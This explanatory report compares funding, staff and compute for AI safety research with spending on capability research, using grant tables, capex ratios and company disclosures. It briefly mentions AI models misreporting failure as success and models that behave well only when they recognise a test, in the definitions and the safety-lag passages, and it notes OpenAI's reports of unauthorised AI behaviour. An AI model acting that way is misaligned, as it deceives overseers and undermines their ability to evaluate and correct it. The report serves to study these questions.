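# Funding for AI Safety Research and AI Capability Research, and the Gap Between Them

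## What is meant by a funding asymmetry and a capability gap

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry puts far more money, staff and computing power into making its systems more capable than into making them safe. This difference is the funding asymmetry. People who worry about it often say it also produces a "capability gap", a phrase they use for two different things. Some mean that developers who stress safety end up with weaker models, while others mean that safety methods cannot keep up with the models everybody is building. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own name and evidence.

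### Capability research, safety research and alignment research

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things faster or more cheaply. For example, a team might find a training algorithm that lets a model reach the same test score with half the chips. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes evaluation (testing what a model can and will do), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. It also includes anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything in the training data so that an operator can step in. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend, for instance by training a model to admit that it failed at a task when it could have claimed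 success.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a rough equation from industrial safety to show how these kinds of work fit together:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

Alignment research is one of several routes to safety. It lowers the hazard, which is the danger that comes from the model itself. Monitoring lowers exposure because operators notice trouble sooner, and robustness research lowers vulnerability by hardening systems against attacks and unusual situations. The equation is notional, and its multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact.

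Training a model from human feedback can advance both safety and capability. People pick the better of two answers from a model, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they picked. When raters mark down lies and dangerous advice, this is alignment research. But raters also reward code that runs and summaries that capture the main point. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that training on such preferences can make the model more intelligent in general, because users like smarter models. Within truthfulness, they count greater accuracy as a capability gain and place honesty and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) more clearly under safety.

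So it matters whether research is classified by its purpose or by its effects. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on its own computing, it counted alignment, interpretability and evaluation as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want auditors to check such disclosures, and would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Under that rule, a good deal of training from human feedback would presumably no longer count as safety work. According to Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, the simplest workable rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject this rule,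 partly because it would leave companies no room to spend their remaining computing power on safety, but they would still rather count harmless work as capability work than count capability work as harmless.

This bias is sensible for people who want to slow AI down, but it makes the asymmetry look larger than it is. A company that classifies its own projects as safety or capability research has reason to err toward making the asymmetry look smaller.

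### Where the worry comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans get broken, and with some technologies a single violation is enough to defeat the ban's purpose. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against destructive nanotechnology should come before the means of attack spread. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He thought it was dangerous, but that humanity would have to face it at some point anyway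 and that it could help with the other dangers.

Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to AI research. They argued that a method that raises both a safety score and general ability may not make anyone safer, since a more able model avoids some mistakes but can also do more damage. They asked researchers to measure both effects and to improve safety relative to capability. Their example used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models that classify the photographs more accurately also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, but some methods improved anomaly detection without much change in accuracy. This shows only that such progress is possible on one narrow task.

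The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, turns differential technological development into bookkeeping. An AI company divides its computing power among capability research (a share $x$), safety research ($s$) and serving customers ($i$), so that

$$x + s + i = 1.$$

Any extra share for safety has to come out of capability research or out of what customers get.

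### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability at a given date. Its developers begin by collecting and cleaning data. They then pre-train the model, which processes enormous amounts of material, mostly from the internet, and learns to predict some of it from the rest. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The result is a "base model", which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as having general background knowledge and capabilities. In fine-tuning or, more broadly, post-training, the developers train the base model on selected examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and does particular tasks well. They then test the model, build it into products, release it, and keep monitoring and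 updating it.

Safety researchers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, shape behaviour in post-training, run evaluations before release, and watch for misuse afterwards, but safety work often comes late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that late fixes cost more than early ones, and they cite an estimate that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. That estimate comes from a 1984 report on aircraft procurement, so the figure is weak evidence about language models.

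Post-training is also a stage where the two kinds of research are hard to separate, because developers use it both to align models and to give them new abilities. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its base models predict text they have not seen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. If thezvi's reading is even roughly right, much of the improvement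 in models' abilities in those years came in the same stage of development as the work on their behaviour.

### Money, people and compute

Safety research can be short of money, people or compute (the processing power of the chips that train, test and run AI systems). A shortage of one doesn't necessarily mean an equal shortage of the others. Pre-training uses a lot of compute, while fine-tuning takes a lot of human labour. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as many chips as training a frontier model. Anthropic has an interest in how the public interprets its numbers, but the point seems right. A developer could accurately report that it devotes a fifth of its researchers and a twentieth of its chips to safety.

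The resources also differ in how quickly they can be supplied. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that Gan quotes, so management can in principle reassign chips quickly, but experienced researchers take years to train. A foundation can pay the salary of a researcher outside the companies and still be unable to get that person access to an unreleased model.

A safety share, the fraction of a total that goes to safety research, is hard to interpret without knowing what the total includes. According to Anthropic figures reported by Infobae, safety research used 6 percent of the company's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, but 12 percent of the portion that AI agents directed.

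Percentage shares also don't show absolute amounts. In the scenario Gan uses, capability research gets 50 percent of a company's compute, safety research gets 5 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. After six months, both have twice as much compute as before. The ratio is still ten to one but the absolute difference has doubled, so both optimists and pessimists could accurately cite the company's accounts.

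### The model gap and the safety lag

The model gap is the difference in measured ability between models from developers that emphasize safety and the best models available at the same time. The safety lag is the gap between what current models can do and what safety methods can assure about them.

Suppose that a cautious company's model solves 60 problems out of 100 and a rival's model solves 80. Both companies have good evidence that their models refuse to help with weapons and do not sabotage the work they are given. The model gap is 20 points, and there is little or no safety lag. Now suppose that the cautious company closes the model gap with a new model that solves 85 problems, but nobody can tell whether this model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. There is now a large safety lag.

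The second situation is the one developers worry about in public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that reliable testing before release has become harder. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. Both concerns apply no matter whose model is ahead.

The model gap matters because some research teams argue that their motives are the best in the field, so they must build strong AI before less careful people do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could keep such a lead, and would rather the resources went to safety research. If stressing safety also made a team's models weaker, the team would struggle to gain the lead in the first place.

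A remedy for one problem can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Giving the cautious company more chips for capability research would shrink the model gap but might well widen the safety lag. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for capabilities to advance at a pace that lets risk prevention keep up. That proposal is aimed at the safety lag. If every company slowed down equally, the model gap could stay the same.

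### From budgets to models

The argument that less funding for safety research increases danger depends on several steps, each of which could fail. It assumes that less funding reduces research output, and that less output leads to either weaker models from the developers that stress safety or weaker assurance about all developers' models.

Economists measure how output responds to an input such as funding with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by one percent. Gan assumes an elasticity of 1/2 for capability research and compute, so halving the compute cuts the pace of progress to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71 percent, of what it was. If safety research responded in the same way, a tenth of the compute would still yield about a third of the output ($1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$). But Gan chose the value for a scenario and did not estimate it from data, and the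 elasticity may differ between the two kinds of research.

The step from output to weaker models is less certain, because a model's capabilities depend on its developer's own capability budget rather than on industry totals. A company with 100 units of compute that gives 10 percent to safety has 90 left for everything else, which is still more than the 59.4 left to a rival with 60 units that gives 1 percent. Cautious developers will have weaker models if they are also the poorer ones, if they give enough to safety to fall behind rivals of similar size, or if safety measures make the model itself worse, an effect researchers call the alignment tax.

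Weaker assurance follows more directly from a shortage of safety research. But capability research sometimes improves safety too, without separate safety funding. Pre-training, for example, has made models more robust as well as more accurate. The larger these spillovers are, the less harm a small safety budget does.

### Structural or temporary

A gap is structural if it persists as long as incentives and the nature of the research stay the same. It is temporary if it closes as the field matures or its budget grows, even without a change in incentives.

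Even without data, there are reasons to suspect a structural gap. Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. In economic terms, safety research has a positive externality because it benefits people other than those who decide whether to do it, and companies tend to underspend on such work. Commercial competition also discourages spending on safety. Homeland Security Newswire contrasts Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, with the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and kept research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks. Two hand-picked cases prove little, but the difference they suggest between scientific and commercial rivals is plausible.

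The nature of the research may matter too. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it will not do something takes a long run of trials without a failure. A tester needs roughly 3,000 such trials to say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and roughly 30,000 for one in 10,000. Money buys more trials, but more trials do not help much if the model behaves differently under test.

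The temporary reading would gain support if the safety share of the same total, under the same sorting rule, rose over several years without a new law or an agreement between companies. It would also gain support if, once budgets had grown, safety methods arrived sooner after the abilities they are meant to cover. Hendrycks and Mazeika think something like this happened with anomaly detection, where an early start led to more mature methods. For the model gap, the temporary reading would gain support if cautious developers caught up as they grew.

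The structural reading gains support if safety budgets multiply but the safety lag does not narrow, or if cautious developers keep falling behind rivals with the same resources. It also gains support if the safety share changes only when someone changes the incentives, and falls back when those incentives are removed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a hint of this. In it, the company, an interested party, forecasts that its own figures would shift if developers coordinated on pacing the frontier.

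In practice, incentives usually change while budgets grow. If a country passes a safety law in the same year that its AI companies double their safety budgets, a narrower gap the next year is weak evidence for either reading.

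## Money and people for safety research outside the AI companies

Safety researchers outside the companies that build frontier models rely heavily on a small group of philanthropic funders. Manifund, a grantmaking platform and one of the smaller funders, lists thirteen of them in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). As of November 1, 2026, the listed amounts add up to about $0.57 billion in grants for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

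| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | a staff member's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | an estimate that starts from $130M of grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | a target from a hiring page that is no longer online |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | an upper limit across all its causes |
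| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | its own running total, mostly from one grant round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | an estimate |
| Seven other funders | $22M | $218M | plans, estimates and private communications |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

Manifund describes many of these numbers as best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field and makes small grants of its own. Manifund does not expect this double counting to change the overall picture much, though it could be more than negligible because several of the funders pool or direct other donors' money. Two of them, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, account for $300 million of the 2026 total, or about 16 percent. But the table counts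 a grant twice only if the original donor is also listed, and Manifund does not say how often that happens.

A bigger problem is that the digest covers the whole field, including policy work, training and advocacy, so many of the grants don't pay for research. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a fund that paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. Some of them do research, while others do communications or lobby for regulation. If half of the 2026 money went to research (a guess for illustration), the research total would be about $0.9 billion.

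### How firm the largest figures are

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the expected total. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says the organisation is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it adds up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

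Coefficient's public database is evidently incomplete, so it gives a much smaller total for 2026. In the autumn it listed about $287 million for the same two funds, while Coefficient said it had committed $352 million in August alone. The database lacked, for instance, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

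Even if Coefficient commits $1 billion, its grantees will not spend that much in 2026. More than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, covers three. Together they add at least $138 million to the 2026 commitments but only about $58 million to each year's spending, if the grantees spend the money evenly.

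The figure in the OpenAI Foundation's row is the least reliable of the large ones. The foundation is a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. *Resilience in the age of AI* also mentions over $1 billion across all programmes within a year. AI resilience includes defence against pandemics, cyber defence, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. If the foundation split Manifund's figure of $250 million equally among these four areas, model safety would get about $63 million. The real split could be very different, because the foundation had not published a list of the grants by November 1.

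The zero for 2025 looks about right, though the OpenAI Foundation did give money away that year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that a tax filing shows grants of about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Nearly all of this seems to have gone to community groups, since Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) counts $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them. In 2024 the foundation gave $7.6 million, of which about $2 million was for AI safety. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, but those sums cover everything it funds, including medicine.

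The other rows could be too high or too low. In an earlier edition of the digest, its compiler put Longview at $350 million for 2026 by doubling a half-year figure. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds animal welfare out of its $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expected to give $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. One analyst classified about $29 million of the fund's $34 million in 2025 grants as AI-related. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025 but also funds research that accelerates AI capabilities.

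### A few donors

Most of this money comes from very few people. Coefficient's main backers are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. In the recruitment post *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient grantmaker expects around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the total expected for 2026. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Together, Tuna, Moskovitz and the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is in OpenAI, account for nearly 70 percent of the expected 2026 total.

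The field's budget depends partly on how fast Coefficient can make decisions. According to the recruitment post, a new Coefficient grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and when Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. A commenter found this hard to believe. He said that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions with temporary staff. The grantmaker replied that some good organisations are waiting in Coefficient's queue, that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and that some want to diversify their funders but find money from other sources scarcer. This exchange suggests that a group's access to funding depends a good deal on a single funder's attention, though whether the field as a whole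 can absorb more money is a separate question.

Funders also differ in their financial independence from AI companies. Coefficient donates any equity it gets in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants may affect. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, almost all of them equity in OpenAI and rights to more. A large part of the money for outside safety research therefore now depends on the value of a company that does capability research, though this doesn't mean that the foundation's grants are biased.

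### Governments and company gifts

Manifund's total doesn't list government funding. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies, so only part of that is public money. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US counterpart of the British institute, run AI Forge. It pays for university research on interpretability, robustness and control through one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

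AI companies also support outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in late 2023. The fund has had just over $10 million in total. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one group of 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5 million. In October 2026, Nvidia committed compute that it values at $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

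Governments also employ safety staff directly. In September 2025, an analyst estimated that the UK institute had 75 safety staff, the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, had 50, and the American centre had 10. Assuming each person costs $300,000 a year, all 135 would cost about $40 million annually, not counting compute. The headcounts are rough, but even five times that amount would equal only about a tenth of the philanthropic total for 2026.

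### How many people work on safety

The same analyst had estimated in 2022 that 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy. The 2025 estimate was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, or 1,100 in total. For the 2025 count, the analyst searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time staff each had. The technical list has 70 organisations with 645 staff, about 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025. The non-technical list has 45 organisations with 489 staff.

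An exponential curve fitted to the data from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 24 percent a year in the number of technical organisations and 21 percent a year in technical staff. At that rate, the number of technical staff doubles in a little under four years.

Commenters raised several objections:

- **Who counts.** The analyst counted people at safety organisations, which is different from counting people who work on safety. A safety researcher in academia pointed out that many colleagues there don't use the label, and thought that the undercount was larger than the overcount. The analyst agreed that people who split their time were missing.
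- **Missing organisations.** One commenter thought that dozens were absent, and another suggested looking at Chinese research institutes.
- **Broad institutes.** An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the analyst had down for 25 people, guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant.
- **The curve.** Growth seemed to flatten in 2025. The analyst replied that the year wasn't over, so the data lacked some new organisations.

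The lists have other problems. Apart Research appears twice among the technical organisations, once with 10 people and once with 40, and Epoch AI is on both the technical and the non-technical list. The lists also give only one staff figure per organisation. If the analyst applied that figure to every year since the organisation's founding, the curve includes new organisations but not hiring at existing ones, so it probably understates growth.

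About 90 of the 620 technical staff work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, which leaves roughly 530 elsewhere, or around 500 without the duplicate entry. The number could easily be twice as high if it included academics who never call their work AI safety. The field would still be small, and it is growing much more slowly than its funding. Expected grants for 2026 are 3.3 times those of 2025, while at 21 percent annual growth the field of 1,100 people would add only about 230.

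### One ratio with two denominators

How much more money goes into capability than into outside safety research? The answer depends mostly on what one counts as capability spending.

Many comparisons use the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which goes largely to data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' guidance for the year. The total was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Dividing $730 billion by the $1.85 billion in expected grants gives a ratio of about 395 to 1.

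The alternative is to use the research budget of a single AI company. OpenAI's reported accounts don't separate research from other costs, but its total costs give an upper limit. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, not counting shares paid to staff. At that rate, costs for a full year would be $84 billion. The ratio would be about 45 to 1 if all of that went to research, and 23 to 1 if half did.

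OpenAI's cash burn does not measure its research budget. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company was on track to burn that amount over the year. Cash burn is what a company spends beyond what it takes in, so it would fall if customers paid more, even if research spending stayed the same.

The two ratios differ by a factor of almost nine because their denominators measure different things. The four companies' capital spending is too broad in some ways, because it includes chips used to answer customers' questions, data centres rented to other businesses, and Meta's social networks. It also counts the full price of equipment in one year, although the equipment will last for several. But it omits researchers' salaries, electricity and the spending of every other AI developer.

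OpenAI's costs are closer to what a developer spends on making models, but they include running ChatGPT and any safety research OpenAI does itself, and they leave out its rivals. Adding them to the capital spending figure would count some of the same chips twice, because OpenAI rents computing power from cloud companies. The ratio for capability research across the whole industry is probably between 23 to 1 and 395 to 1, since OpenAI is only one of several large developers and much capital spending has nothing to do with research.

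Both ratios also leave safety research inside the companies out of the numerator, so neither measures how much the world spends on safety. If safety made up just 1 percent of OpenAI's costs, it would come to $840 million a year, almost half of all the outside grants expected for 2026.

Spending of $100 billion on capability and $250–400 million on safety gives a ratio of 250–400 to 1, not the 10,000 to 1 that people sometimes quote based on those figures. Even using the four companies' capital spending in 2026, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require safety funding to be just $73 million, which is less than Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone.

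### Whether the ratio is narrowing

Coefficient provides the best evidence on the trend because it reports three years in the same categories. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies' capital spending was about $250 billion in 2024, or roughly 1,500 times Coefficient's commitments that year. In 2026 the ratio should be around 730 to 1, about half the 2024 ratio. The difference in dollars has nearly tripled since 2024, from about $250 billion to about $729 billion.

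Total expected grants from all funders are also growing faster than the four companies' spending, rising by more than 200 percent. The companies spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 93 percent from $257.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report. OpenAI's costs also seem to be growing more slowly than grants. They rose by about 25 percent between the second and third quarters, which would amount to about 140 percent over a year, though two quarters are limited evidence.

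The ratio has probably narrowed for money promised in 2026. The case is weaker for money that researchers actually spend in 2026, because the largest grants cover several years. If capital spending grows by 93 percent over the full year, grants must reach $1.09 billion to keep the ratio unchanged. If Coefficient gave no more than in 2025 and everyone else met expectations, grants would total $1.26 billion and the ratio would still narrow a little. If the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million also failed to appear, the total would fall to about $1.01 billion and the ratio would widen.

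Donors have increased their grants even though no new law or agreement between AI companies required it, which fits the view that the funding gap is temporary. But Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation account for about two thirds of the expected increase. If either changed its plans, much of the narrowing of the gap could disappear within a year.

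## How AI companies divide compute and staff between safety and capability

Outside grants pay for only part of the world's safety research, because the companies that build frontier models also do their own, on a scale few outside researchers could afford. Published figures on how these companies divide their compute between safety and capability are rare. In an estimate published on September 17, 2026, Anthropic said safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in the week of July 13–20.

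### How Anthropic arrived at 6 percent

Projects that serve safety and capability equally are hard to classify. Anthropic counted them as capability, according to Soni, who covered the disclosure for Reuters. This is why the company calls its estimate conservative. The more mixed work there is, the more conservative the estimate. If mixed work took a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share to 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would raise it to 16 percent.

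But this rule covers only research split evenly between safety and capability. If Anthropic sorted everything else by its main purpose, a project that was 60 percent safety and 40 percent capability counted entirely as safety. Such errors would inflate the safety share, so the estimate may be less conservative than it sounds.

One week's figure also doesn't establish an average, because the safety share of research compute can change when a training run starts or ends. Suppose safety research uses 6 of 100 units of research compute. If a training run that used 50 units ends and the company temporarily uses those chips to serve customers, the safety share rises to 12 percent, even though safety researchers have no more chips than before. There is no sign that Anthropic picked a flattering week.

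News reports disagree about what Anthropic's other figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni describes it as the share of AI-directed research devoted to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all AI research compute that goes to AI-driven research, in which case it would not measure safety work.

Soni is almost certainly right. Infobae, Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) all describe the figure the same way. Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research, which makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. Ghaffary calls the work "safety monitoring", which seems too narrow because Anthropic's category includes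 alignment and interpretability.

Together the two figures say something about who directs the work. Let $a$ be the fraction of research compute that AI agents direct, and $h$ the safety share of the rest. Then

$$0.06 = 0.12\,a + h\,(1-a).$$

Since $h$ can't be negative, agents directed at most half of the research compute that week, allowing for rounding. If they directed a quarter of it, the safety share of the rest, $h$, was 4 percent, and agents directed half of the compute used for safety research. A quarter is a reasonable guess because Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research work in August, though that figure measures work rather than compute. The safety share may be higher for agents simply because people still direct the largest training runs.

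### What the share prospectus adds

A share of research compute doesn't show how much money is involved. For that, the best source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on October 26 in preparation for selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combines the filing's figures with two estimates of its own:

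| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

If 6 percent of the $5.93 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on compute for safety research in six months, or roughly $710 million a year. That would be 4 percent of its total compute bill. The estimate is rough because it applies a figure from one week in July to the preceding six months, and the $5.93 billion includes the staff's everyday use of Claude. Still, $710 million is large compared with the $1.85 billion that outside funders expect to grant in 2026. Only one of those funders, Coefficient Giving, expects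 to give more.

Training, research and internal use cost about five times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If the safety share stayed the same, spending on safety compute also grew fivefold. Even if the share fell from 12 percent to 6 percent, spending would have grown by about 150 percent. A safety team could therefore have far more chips than last year but a smaller share of the company's compute. Anthropic's data cover only one week, so they can't show whether this happened.

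Chips are only part of the cost of safety research. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which compute made up a little over half. The proportion was similar in 2025, when compute and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion, according to an earlier draft of the prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The rest includes safety researchers' salaries, marketing, and fees to sales partners. The company's main cost lines are the cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety has no separate line, so investors can't tell from these totals how much the company spends on it.

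The filing also doesn't explain how management divides compute among training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic could therefore sell the compute it uses for safety experiments to customers instead.

thezvi read the filing closely and thinks Anthropic downplays its willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic actually pays, because a company that wants to sell shares has reason to sound careful with money and could be spending more on safety than it advertises.

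Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's account of the filing. Six percent of that would be about 320 people. The analyst who counted the field in 2025 found only about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Anthropic has grown since then, and many of its employees don't do research. But Anthropic says that safety research often needs more people and fewer chips, so safety probably has a larger share of its researchers than of its research compute. The count of 90 was most likely too low, perhaps because it left out people who work on safeguards and evaluation inside product teams.

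### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

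OpenAI's pledge was for a fifth of the compute it had secured by the 2023 announcement, so the amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 percent of the total four years later. The announcement also spread the compute over those four years without giving a schedule. OpenAI could have provided a fifth of its 2023 capacity every year, a twentieth each year, or almost nothing until the end.

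In May 2024, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. Anonymous sources familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members and their work into other research groups.

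In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the promise as a commitment of at least 20 percent of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This sounds more generous because it is no longer limited to compute secured by July 2023, but it also covers more kinds of work. The 2023 promise was for compute to work on one research problem, the alignment of superintelligence, while Altman's version might also count filters that screen ChatGPT conversations. A company could therefore meet the 2024 version without giving alignment researchers any more chips.

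Superalignment's fate fits the view that the gap is structural. A safety share that management grants voluntarily can disappear when products need the same chips, and nobody outside the company could check it. But this is only one unusual case. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so office politics may explain part of what happened to his team.

OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's disclosure don't show which company gives safety a larger share of its compute. OpenAI's 20 percent was a promise about a stock of compute in 2023, while Anthropic's 6 percent is an estimate of one week's research use in 2026.

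### What the other developers make public

Outsiders have only partial information about how most developers divide compute and staff between safety and capability. The day before Anthropic published its estimate, OpenAI said that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, and it released six such reports. The reports help outsiders judge how OpenAI's models behave, but they don't show how many people or chips the company uses to prevent unexpected or unauthorised behaviour.

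Staff numbers for OpenAI come mainly from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had once worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He was counting people who worked on long-term risks, whereas OpenAI would presumably also count staff who work on misuse, privacy and child safety.

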